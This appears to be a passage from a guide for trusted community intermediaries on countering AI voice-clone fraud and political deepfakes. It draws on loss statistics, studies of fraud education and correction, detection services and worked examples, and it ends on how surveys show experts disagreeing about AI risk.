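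## Stopping AI-enabled fraud and impersonation

A fraudulent phone call is an emergency for one household, and the neighbours may never hear about it. The caller may use a clone of a grandson's voice or claim to be a tax official. Other frauds start with a fake video of a prime minister recommending an investment. Victims need someone to check the story with, but fraudsters often tell them not to talk to anyone.

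### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for most of the losses. Reported losses to "distress" scams, in which someone imitates a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million.

| Type of fraud | All losses reported to IC3, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI share |
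|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7% |
| Fake payment requests to businesses | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and fake relatives | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Fake government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 1% |

"AI-related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. A grandmother who never suspected that the voice was a copy won't mention AI, so her loss is missing from the $893 million figure. But the figure could include money someone lost on a fake "AI trading robot", even if the criminals used no AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right, because so many victims can't tell that AI was used, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

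Many fraud victims never report their losses. According to CyberGuy's *Why scammers are targeting grandparents harder than ever*, older Americans reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, in 2024, but the agency estimated that the real total might be as high as $81.5 billion. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America similarly estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times IC3's figures, so it seems to have scaled up IC3's numbers. If so, any errors in which cases were labeled as AI-enabled carried over.

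Losses to impersonation are far larger than the figures for AI-related fraud. The FTC recorded $3.5 billion in losses to imposters in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Losses to fake government officials rose by 17% in the FTC's data, to about $920 million, but almost doubled in IC3's. Victims choose where to report, so some of either rise may reflect changes in reporting. Messengers don't need to know whether a caller used AI, because they would give the same advice either way.

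### How the fraud works on its victim

CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) summarises an FTC warning from November. A caller posing as a grandchild claims to need money at once for bail or car repairs, begs the grandparent to keep it secret and asks for a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or the numbers on the back of gift cards. The caller may have learned the family's names and home towns from social media. In another FTC alert, the attorney Emily Wu adds that the caller may speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different. The caller may also claim to be under a gag order, hand the phone to a "lawyer", or send someone to the door to collect cash.

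Urgency and secrecy keep the victim from checking the story with anyone, and the familiar voice makes checking seem unnecessary or even cruel. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences (cited in Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*).

Listening more carefully does little to help people detect synthetic speech. *How to Protect Your Family From Deepfakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 529 people heard real and synthetic speech. They caught 73% of the fakes when they heard a clip by itself, and practice added less than 4 percentage points. In a study published in 2025, people judged a cloned voice to belong to its real owner about 80% of the time.

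Under the model of belief change, a familiar voice is now weak evidence of who is calling. Suppose a grandmother thinks there is a 20% chance that an urgent request for money is genuine. Her grandson always sounds like himself, and a clone sounds like him 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Recognising his voice should raise her belief only to about 24%. Now suppose the family has agreed on a secret word, which her grandson would remember 90% of the time and a criminal would know 1% of the time. If the caller gives the word, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90 and her belief should rise to about 96%. If the caller can't, it should fall to about 2%.

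A frightened person is unlikely to reason this way, so a third person can help. She hasn't heard the sobbing, and the victim has already broken the secrecy by talking to her. IC3 describes an FBI programme, Operation Level Up, that finds people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment frauds and tells them what is happening. It contacted 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them had not realised that they were being cheated. IC3 estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, but there was no comparison group, and some would have stopped paying anyway. A network that waits for people to ring with their suspicions would miss most victims like these, so messengers should also ask questions when someone mentions a new online friend who gives investment advice.

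### What the messenger should do

The first step is to get the victim off the phone. The FTC hands out a bookmark advising grandparents to stop, refuse to be rushed and check with a family member. Illingworth suggests deciding in advance never to send money within an hour of being asked.

The victim should then call the supposed relative on a number she already has, never one the caller gave her or the one that just called her. If the call came to a landline, she should use another phone or wait five minutes, since the fraudster may have stayed on the line. The check has to use a channel the fraudster doesn't control. A finance employee at the engineering firm Arup was suspicious of an email, but he transferred HK$200 million after joining a video meeting with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and several colleagues.

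Calling back on a known number is still a good check for most families. SecureWorld warns that this is no longer reliable, and criminals can take over a phone number by tricking the phone company. But IC3 received only 971 complaints about such takeovers in 2025, compared with 32,424 about fake officials. When a large sum is involved, families should also speak to a second relative or use the family word.

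The family should agree on a code word aloud, avoid any word that appears on social media, and never text it. The person asking for help has to say the word, and the listener gives no hints. If a real grandson forgets it, his grandmother can still hang up and call him back.

If money has moved, the victim should call her bank at once on the number printed on her card, not one from a message, because some of the costliest frauds begin with a fake security alert that tells people to move their money to "protect" it. In 2025 IC3 asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, the share was about half. These cases are a tiny fraction of the million or so complaints IC3 received, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary victim's chances, and cash handed to a courier is presumably much harder to recover.

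Reporting fraud can also protect other people. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri reported sending over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and IC3 had the account frozen. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

Shame keeps many victims from reporting fraud or asking for help, and older people sometimes hide it from their families. The messenger should not ask how anyone could have believed such a story. She might say that organised criminals do this for a living, then ask whether the person feels safe and has someone to stay with that night. Operation Level Up referred 38 people for suicide intervention in 2025, so asking about safety deserves as much care as asking about the bank.

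Most of this procedure is advice, and no randomised trial appears to have tested whether having a secret word or a habit of calling back reduces the money families lose. Many ways of spreading the advice also appear to lack such trials. *Spoil your grandkids not scammers*, from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, offers free placemats about the fraud to places that serve meals to older people. The placemats are cheap and sensible, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

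### Trials of fraud education

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* reports the trial closest to a messenger programme, in which volunteers telephoned 895 people whom American postal inspectors had identified as past fraud victims. Some heard a warning about a particular fraud, others heard about a different fraud, and a control group answered questions about television. Two or four weeks later, callers tried a mock version of the first fraud on all of them. Both warnings made people less likely to fall for it. Those who had heard about that exact fraud were more likely to refuse outright, but their advantage seemed to fade, while the effect of the warning about a different fraud held up better. This is stronger evidence than a quiz would provide because people had to respond to an actual call.

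*Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022) tested short online lessons on a representative sample of American adults. A brief video or text made people less willing to put money into fraudulent investments but didn't put them off investing in general. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, people who had seen only one lesson did no better than the control group six months later, while those who had a reminder at three months still did better.

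Playing a game may teach people to recognise scams better than watching videos. In *ShieldUp! (2025)*, researchers randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a 15-minute game about scams, watch warning videos and read safety tips, or play an unrelated game. The scam game moderately improved people's ability to recognise scams, and this benefit was still present after 21 days. The videos and tips produced a smaller improvement. Both approaches also made people more suspicious of genuine offers at first, but this wore off within the 21 days.

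Suspicion of genuine messages would seriously weaken a network that relies on people believing its warnings, but it isn't inevitable. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* that well-timed lessons increased trust in digital financial services among small businesses in Nigeria.

*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of teaching older adults in China to spot online fraud. All 144 participants received reading material, and three-quarters also took part in a simulation. Some chatted with an AI system playing a scammer, some tried to talk an AI "victim" out of paying, and some only read a scam conversation. Those who had helped a victim scored highest on spotting the scammer's tactics, followed by those who had faced the scammer. Both groups clearly outscored the people who had only the reading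 material. Group membership accounted for about 17% of the variation in ranked scores, a substantial effect.

The helpers may have learned more simply because they stayed in the conversation, whereas many people facing a scammer lost interest and left before he had used all his tactics. About a month later, the differences between the groups had disappeared. Only 84 people came back, with as few as 17 in a group, so the follow-up could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit. The test also included no genuine messages, so it couldn't show whether people had become better at telling scams from genuine messages.

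These trials suggest that the effect of a single library talk will wear off within months, perhaps weeks. A messenger who sees people every week can easily repeat the advice, and could ask them to practise by advising each other. But none of the trials tested a live call in a relative's cloned voice, and there is much less evidence on whether a carer or bank clerk can interrupt a fraud already under way.

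### When criminals copy the messenger

A network makes its messengers well known and widely trusted, which also makes them more attractive to impersonate. Illingworth reports that criminals put a synthetic voice on real footage of Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, to sell a fake trading platform as a government "tax dividend". The Australian financial regulator attributes A$7.4 million in reported losses to impersonators of eleven public figures, including Albanese. The FBI warned twice in 2025 about people posing as senior American officials in messages.

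Criminals also impersonate the people who help fraud victims. In a recovery scam, someone offers to get a victim's lost money back and then steals more. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a scheme in which fraudsters posed as employees of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with $1.4 billion in losses, though some of that may be money the victims had lost in the original fraud.

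A pastor whose sermons are online has already given scammers plenty of audio for cloning his or her voice. Taking the recordings down would deprive housebound parishioners of the sermons and achieve little, because a few seconds of speech can be enough. A secret word for confirming the pastor's identity doesn't protect a whole congregation either, since if 200 people know it, one of them will soon tell someone who shouldn't have it.

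A public rule about what messengers will never do works better. The FTC tells people that it will never demand money, make threats, tell them to transfer money or promise a prize. A network could announce that its messengers never ask for money, gift cards, bank codes or secrecy. Criminals gain nothing from knowing the rule, because a request for gift cards reveals the fraud even if the voice is a perfect copy of the pastor's. The real pastor has to keep the rule without exception. If a flood leaves a family homeless, he can raise money at the Sunday service, but he can't text people for it that night.

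Genuine messages should also be easy to check without replying to them. The network can leave links and phone numbers out of its texts, so people use the numbers they already have on paper or ask at the parish office. When a fake appears, the real messenger should say so in person and ask the other messengers to repeat the warning. A rule against asking for money does not help people spot a fake doctor who gives dangerous advice about medicine, so patients need to confirm any unexpected medical instruction with the surgery.

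### An example from the first call to the report

Suppose Ruth, who is 79, answers her landline at 10.40 and hears her grandson Daniel crying. He says he has caused a car accident and she mustn't tell his mother. A "lawyer" takes over and asks for $3,000 by bank transfer now and $9,000 in cash, which a courier will collect at one o'clock. Ruth sends the transfer from her tablet. Then she rings Grace, who runs the church lunch club, and asks for a lift to the bank.

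Ruth won't say what the money is for. Grace doesn't press her, but mentions that people have been getting calls about relatives in trouble and asks whether anyone has told Ruth to keep something secret. Ruth starts to cry. Grace drives over and suggests they call Daniel before doing anything else. Ruth uses her mobile, in case the caller is still on the landline. Daniel doesn't answer, which proves nothing, so she rings his mother, who reaches him through his office. He is at his desk and has not had an accident.

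At 11.20 Ruth calls the number on her bank card, reports the transfer as fraud and asks the bank to recall it. Grace sits beside her but doesn't touch the tablet or ask for a password. They then ring the police about the courier, and Ruth agrees not to open the door. While she still remembers the details, they write down what the callers said, when they rang, how much was transferred and which account received it. Ruth reports this to IC3 and the FTC, and Grace stays until the afternoon.

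Before leaving, Grace warns Ruth that somebody may call next week offering to recover the $3,000, perhaps claiming to be from the bank, the FBI or the church. With Ruth's permission, Grace tells the network's coordinator what happened without naming Ruth, and by evening the other messengers are warning people about the courier. Ruth and Daniel choose a family word over dinner on Sunday. Grace calls on Monday to see how Ruth is, and makes a note to ask about the word again in three months.

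## Correcting fake images, audio and video in public debate

A fake recording of a politician can reach a whole town before anyone corrects it, whereas a fraudster's call reaches one household. The correction has to reach many of the same people, including some who would like the fake to be true. Much of the content that campaigns make with AI deceives nobody, so a messenger also has to work out what needs correcting.

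### AI in the 2026 campaigns

Deck (2026) reports that American political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times what they spent on such adverts in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the adverts.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has counted a growing number of adverts that use AI. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gave the first count, 33 in May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at 164 by early September, and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) put it at 220 by 11 October. The share of these adverts that disclosed their use of AI fell from 48% in May to less than 30% by October. The true share is probably lower still, because the researchers find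 adverts partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled adverts easier to find.

An advert counts as AI-generated if AI made any part of it, even a handshake that would once have come from stock footage. Other adverts fabricate footage of an opponent speaking. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. A Republican committee had already used a computer-altered version of Talarico to recite social media posts he had written years earlier. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* notes that the words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in lettering that was easy to miss. A messenger who dismissed the committee's advert as "fake" would mislead people, because the video was false but Talarico had written the words.

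Other countries have had similar campaigns. The Brazilian fact-checkers Observatório Lupa found that fake content made with AI rose by 308% from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Brazil’s 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* describes an AI character called Dona Maria, whose profile reached an estimated 100 million people, though her creator denies any electoral purpose. During Hungary's 2026 election, voters saw AI videos warning that one party's victory would take the country into war, and others in which animated vegetables endorsed candidates. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) argues that such material can influence people through repetition and emotion even when it is obviously synthetic.

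It is unclear how much any of this changes votes. Shortly before the American election, both Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, and Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, described the effect on voters as unknown. The spending figures can't settle the question because they don't measure what viewers came to believe. *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, states that a fake recording of an opposition leader helped to swing Slovakia's 2023 election. The recording came out just before the vote and the opposition lost, but that doesn't show that the recording contributed to the loss.

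### From the first report to the follow-up

Imagine a voice message going round a town's WhatsApp groups, in which a candidate for mayor, Elena Ruiz, seems to tell a donor that she will close the hospital. Trusted intermediaries can't correct the message until somebody reports it to them. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) recommends publishing a telephone number where people can send suspicious clips, and describes how 24 Brazilian media organisations shared one WhatsApp number and pooled what they learned. In a small town, the library, the local paper and the churches could all advertise the same number.

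Whoever answers should ask for the file itself, because each copy loses detail that analysts need, and should ask when and where the sender first saw it. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), by two members of WITNESS's staff, describes an alleged conversation involving Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, that reached analysts only as a recording of another device playing it. Analysts had a similar problem with a video of an air strike in Tehran, which someone had filmed from a monitor.

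Next, the network looks for the original. A reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, may show that a "new" photograph is five years old or comes from another country. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, traced a video of a general denouncing President Zelensky to genuine footage from the year before, to which someone had added a fake face and voice. For the Ruiz recording, a volunteer could look for the fundraising event where she supposedly spoke and for anyone else who recorded it. Odd sounds and blurred frames prove little, because compression can cause them in genuine files and a real speaker may sound unnatural when reading a script under pressure.

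The network should also ask Ruiz, but her denial is weak evidence. Suppose she would deny a fake 98% of the time and a genuine but damaging recording 80% of the time. In the model of belief change, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, so a listener who thought the recording was 50% likely to be fake should raise that only to 55%. The network may learn more by asking where she was that evening, who was with her and whether the donor exists. An admission that the recording is real would be very strong evidence, since she would hardly ever make a false one.

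If these checks don't settle the matter, the network can send the file to specialists. It should do so early and keep looking in the meantime, because the rumour may spread before the analysis is finished.

Then somebody has to decide whether answering would spread the fake. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, found that merely repeating a rumour about the American health care law made it more powerful. Later research has seldom found that corrections backfire among people who already know the falsehood, so the risk is mainly to people who have not yet heard it. If the Ruiz recording has reached only one group of twelve people, a member can answer it there. Once it appears in several groups or on several platforms, silence protects few people and a public correction makes sense. False information about when or where to vote deserves an immediate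 answer, because a voter who acts on it may miss the chance to vote.

A correction should start with what is true. GIJN advises journalists to find a verified clip of what the candidate has said on the same subject and put it at the top of the story, and in the headline if possible. The correction should then describe the fake briefly, without a playable copy, and return to the truth at the end. For Ruiz it might read: "Elena Ruiz voted in March to keep the hospital open, and you can watch the vote on the council's website. A voice message saying otherwise is going round. The event it describes did not take place, and two specialists found signs that AI made the voice. Her published plan keeps the hospital's funding unchanged."

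The writer should claim no more than the evidence supports. Nobody can prove, for example, that Ruiz never said such a thing to anyone. If the analysis is inconclusive, the writer can say so and still direct people to her voting record. Coding Rights' *Disassembling the Machine*, a Brazilian guide for groups that take part in public debate, tells them to wait twenty minutes before writing anything, on the grounds that haste helps the attacker. A second person can check the facts in that time.

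The network then shares the correction where the fake spread. If that was a WhatsApp group that nobody at the library belongs to, a member of the group has to post the correction there, because the group won't see it on the library's website. Preferably it should be a short text or voice note that others can forward as easily as the original. A few days later, the same member can ask what people now believe and whether a new version of the fake has appeared.

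A fake released right before an election leaves no time for most of this. The Slovak recording came out just before a two-day period when the law restricted campaigning and limited how journalists could rebut it. In New Hampshire, a magician who cloned President Biden's voice for a call telling people not to vote said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. A network can prepare a month ahead by collecting verified clips of the candidates, their campaigns' direct phone numbers and the election clerk's published rules. It can also tell voters in advance where any real change to a polling place would appear.

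### Who does the specialist analysis

WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers with experts in media forensics. By 2024 it had about 40 experts in 15 teams, some specialising in video, images or audio and others in local context. Newsrooms apply through a form, and WITNESS favours those that lack their own investigators. Someone outside these groups, such as a pastor, would probably have to submit a suspicious clip through a local paper.

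The force often could not rely on software alone. In its first two years, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of cases, and in 33% the experts turned to other methods, such as examining a file's metadata or tracking the accounts that had shared it. Audio made up 64% of the cases, and it is harder to analyse when there is background noise, music or people talking over one another. Detection tools also do worse in languages missing from their training data, and Wojciak and anlen mention trouble with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic.

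Human experts can catch the tools' mistakes. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video that the authorities had presented as evidence against protesters. The experts found that it had reacted to blurring and a red circle that an editor had added to highlight something. In the Morales case, a native Spanish linguist used the recording's rhythm and grammar to help confirm that it was genuine. When the experts didn't know the language or local context, they had to rely on the tools and could not spot these errors. Members of a local network can help because they know how people in the town speak.

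India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes files directly from the public. Meta announced the service, a joint project with an alliance of Indian fact-checkers, in *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024). It opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election. Raina (2024), who heads the unit, explains how it works in *Year of elections*. A person forwards audio or video to a WhatsApp number, where a bot offers short lessons in four languages on spotting synthetic media. Staff review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. When at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit asks its forensic partners for an expert opinion. It then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked, along with any relevant work by its 12 partner fact-checking organisations.

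The three-tool rule saves the experts' time, but a good fake that only two tools detect doesn't reach the forensic partners. Tools trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than it looks. The unit did not analyse still images, and it decides whether AI made a recording, not whether the claim in it is true. During the election it received fewer deepfakes than crudely edited videos with AI voices added.

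Neither organisation has published a standard turnaround time. WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* promises "timely" analysis, but GIJN warns that the force has limited capacity. WITNESS's *Reality Check* describes its first regional force, set up for Brazil's 2026 election to suit a country where information moves fast. A local network should contact a service months before it needs one and ask how long a typical case takes. It should also prepare a holding message in case the answer arrives after the polls close.

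Running a clip through a free online detector is no substitute for having a trusted intermediary check it. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested detectors on AI videos of events such as disasters. For 633 of the 16,038 videos that reviewers examined, all five people who saw the video labelled it real. Detectors did little better than chance on those 633. They did about as badly on a comparison set with the same mix of sources, even though people found those videos easier to recognise as AI-generated.

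If a detector catches 10% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos, a fake is twice as likely to be flagged as a genuine video (a likelihood ratio of 2). Someone who thought a video was 50% likely to be fake should raise that to about 67% after a flag, but lower it only to 49% after a clean result. A messenger who tells her neighbours that "the computer checked it and it's real" has therefore given them almost no evidence that the video is genuine.

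### Who should make the correction

A person who corrects a fake against his own interest is especially convincing, like the engineer who criticises her own employer's product. For the Ruiz recording, that person would be her opponent, who would like it to be genuine.

In experiments, Berinsky tested corrections to the rumour that the 2010 American health care law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. Republicans had opposed the law, and a correction quoting a Republican politician made people more willing to reject the rumour, whatever their politics. The effect appeared only under certain conditions. Planners can seldom count on a rival candidate to correct a fake, but a retired official from the rival's party or a well-known supporter may be easier to persuade.

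John Carey and colleagues compared corrections from credible sources with prebunking, or warning people about a false claim or deceptive technique before they encounter it. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025) reports experiments around the 2022 elections in the United States and Brazil, where many supporters of Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro believed in widespread fraud. Some participants read statements from people who vouched for the results against their own political interest. Others read a warning about false claims of fraud and facts about how officials keep elections secure. Both approaches raised confidence in the elections and reduced belief in fraud, and the effects of prebunking seemed to last longer.

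A follow-up experiment suggested that the facts about election security produced the effect, and that warning people to expect falsehoods added nothing. This is useful to an election clerk, who can explain how her office tests the machines and stores the ballots without mentioning any rumour. It also makes her less dependent on politicians. But she has to know roughly which false claim is coming, and nobody could have predicted a fake conversation about a hospital.

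Evidence from messaging apps is also encouraging. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu worked with a trusted civil society organisation in Zimbabwe that sent a newsletter to 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. They randomised when subscribers received messages correcting false beliefs about COVID-19. Among 864 survey respondents, those who had already received the messages scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on knowledge of the virus, and the share breaking lockdown rules was 30 percentage points lower. The lockdown figure comes from a survey technique that hides each person's answer to encourage honesty, and such estimates are usually imprecise. The subscribers had also chosen to hear from the organisation, so the messages might have less effect on people who hadn't.

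Ordinary group members can also correct each other. In *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard describe an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India. Participants saw false claims in simulated WhatsApp conversations, some with a reply from another user who disputed the claim. These replies substantially reduced belief in the claims, and citing a source seldom made them much more effective. A messenger therefore needn't wait for complete evidence before expressing doubt. However, a confident reply that wrongly called a true story false might work just as well. Members of a real group also know one another, and contradicting a relative is harder than reading an exchange between strangers.

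These experiments corrected written claims, and none used a convincing AI video. False beliefs may be harder to correct when people feel they saw the event themselves.

### What labels and warnings fail to do

Labelling seems easier than sending corrections from group to group. By June 2026, more than 30 American states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political adverts, most often requiring a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). A label shows viewers how an advert was made, which they may well want to know, but not whether to believe it.

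*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written argument about a public policy, such as paying student athletes. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved, how accurate people judged the argument to be or whether they meant to share it.

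This result doesn't show that people ignore warnings about deception. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, points out that the researchers chose less polarising topics and used logical, fact-based arguments whose errors they had corrected. A sound argument doesn't become less sound because a machine wrote it. The data also date from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed. The finding is mildly reassuring for messengers who use AI to draft leaflets, because disclosing AI use did not make the text less convincing. However, older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, and many networks serve older people.

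Warning people that a video is fake does not always stop it from influencing them. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some had read beforehand that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that participants were partly responding to what they thought the task required. The experiments were also fairly small, with 175 to 275 people in each.

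The likely explanation is that a vivid scene stays in the mind and the warning gives people nothing to put in its place. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, similarly thinks that campaign adverts can influence voters who recognise them as AI. A messenger should therefore say what really happened as well as that the video is fake, as the Ruiz correction does with the hospital vote.

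### Do warnings make people doubt the truth?

The main objection to publicly correcting fakes is that people who constantly hear about them may stop believing anything. Ridout says voters are tempted to say, "I don't know what to believe anymore". Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports the same worry among other experts. Politicians can exploit this distrust by calling genuine evidence fake, a benefit that researchers call the "liar's dividend". WITNESS found that in about a third of the cases its Response Force analysed, someone had falsely labelled authentic media as AI. Journalists and activists send the force their hardest disputes, so the share among all suspicious clips could be quite different.

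Experiments support the objection, at least for general warnings. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them tell real videos from fake ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, by Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024), tested fact-checks, media literacy lessons and other common measures in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that they reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Since most news that people see is true, even a small drop in belief in true news could outweigh the benefit of a larger drop in belief in false news.

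The harm may depend on how messengers warn people. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tagging specific false headlines reduced belief in them and had no consistent effect on belief in untagged ones. Correcting the Ruiz recording should therefore do less damage than a talk warning that nobody can trust recordings any more. The extra suspicion may also fade. In the Indian scam game trial, players' doubts about genuine offers had worn off within 21 days.

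The liar's dividend may have limits too. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) found that politicians could win back support by calling a scandal misinformation when people had read about it, but not when they had watched a video of it. The researchers collected their data before today's video generators existed, so video evidence may already be easier to deny. Wojciak and anlen report that scepticism about authentic footage rose sharply in 2025, though their evidence is their own casework, not a survey.

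Some extra doubt may also be justified. A person who used to believe every voice message was too trusting, so a fair test is whether her belief in false items falls more than her belief in true ones. A network can help by confirming true things as well as exposing fakes, although proving that a recording is genuine usually takes more work than finding signs of AI. A messenger who only ever says "fake" gives her neighbours little information when she says it again. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit publishes reports on both authentic and synthetic material, and a town's messengers could do the same: "People have asked whether the mayor really said this. She did, and the full speech is on the council's website."

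### Could a chatbot do the correcting?

A chatbot is available at any hour, never loses patience and can answer the particular argument that someone finds convincing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later, although many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs.

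That model is long out of date, but the finding has held up with newer ones. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the content seems to matter more than the novelty of talking to a machine. Other experiments have used chatbots to bring people closer to the expert consensus on climate change. But chatbots can also promote conspiracy theories when instructed to, so people who make fakes can use them to persuade too.

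Some people may even listen to an AI more readily than to an opponent. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read arguments against their own position on issues such as vaccination. Those told that AI had written the arguments were more open to them than those who thought a human had, apparently because they saw AI as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them.

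This advantage depends on people continuing to see AI as neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when they don't. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to change their minds while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

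Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest warning. The share who abandoned the belief entirely was 34% in the first group and 22% in the second. Participants who had read the strongest warning stayed engaged in the conversation and wrote and argued more, as people tend to do when they are defending their side.

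ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive power even after a direct attack on its credibility. But participants read only one short message in a survey, whereas a partisan may hear for years that chatbots are "woke" or that their makers fund the other side. The experiment also measured beliefs straight after the conversation. Together with the study by Gallegos and colleagues, in which the label "AI" made no difference, it suggests that people care less about whether a machine wrote something than about which political side they associate the machine with.

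A more basic problem with using a chatbot against a local fake is that it can't establish whether Elena Ruiz met a donor last Tuesday unless somebody has found out and published the answer. It can explain how voice cloning works, or why a conspiracy theory about vaccines is wrong, because people have written a great deal about both. If it guesses about the meeting, it may help the fake spread again. A messenger could use a chatbot to prepare for arguments she is likely to hear, or sit with a neighbour while he questions one himself. Someone still has to telephone the campaign, find the recording of the vote and post the answer in the group.

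## Explaining AI risk when experts disagree

A town can find out what Elena Ruiz said to a donor, but nobody can look up whether future AI systems will escape human control. There is also no expert consensus figure like the Czech doctors' 90% to report instead. The number a messenger finds will depend on which researchers were surveyed and how the question was worded.

### What surveys of experts show

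Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views, for example by thinking that a 1% chance of disaster deserves serious work and that people who talk of 50% are exaggerating. The percentages are rough, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and some respondents came through a fellowship for AI safety researchers.

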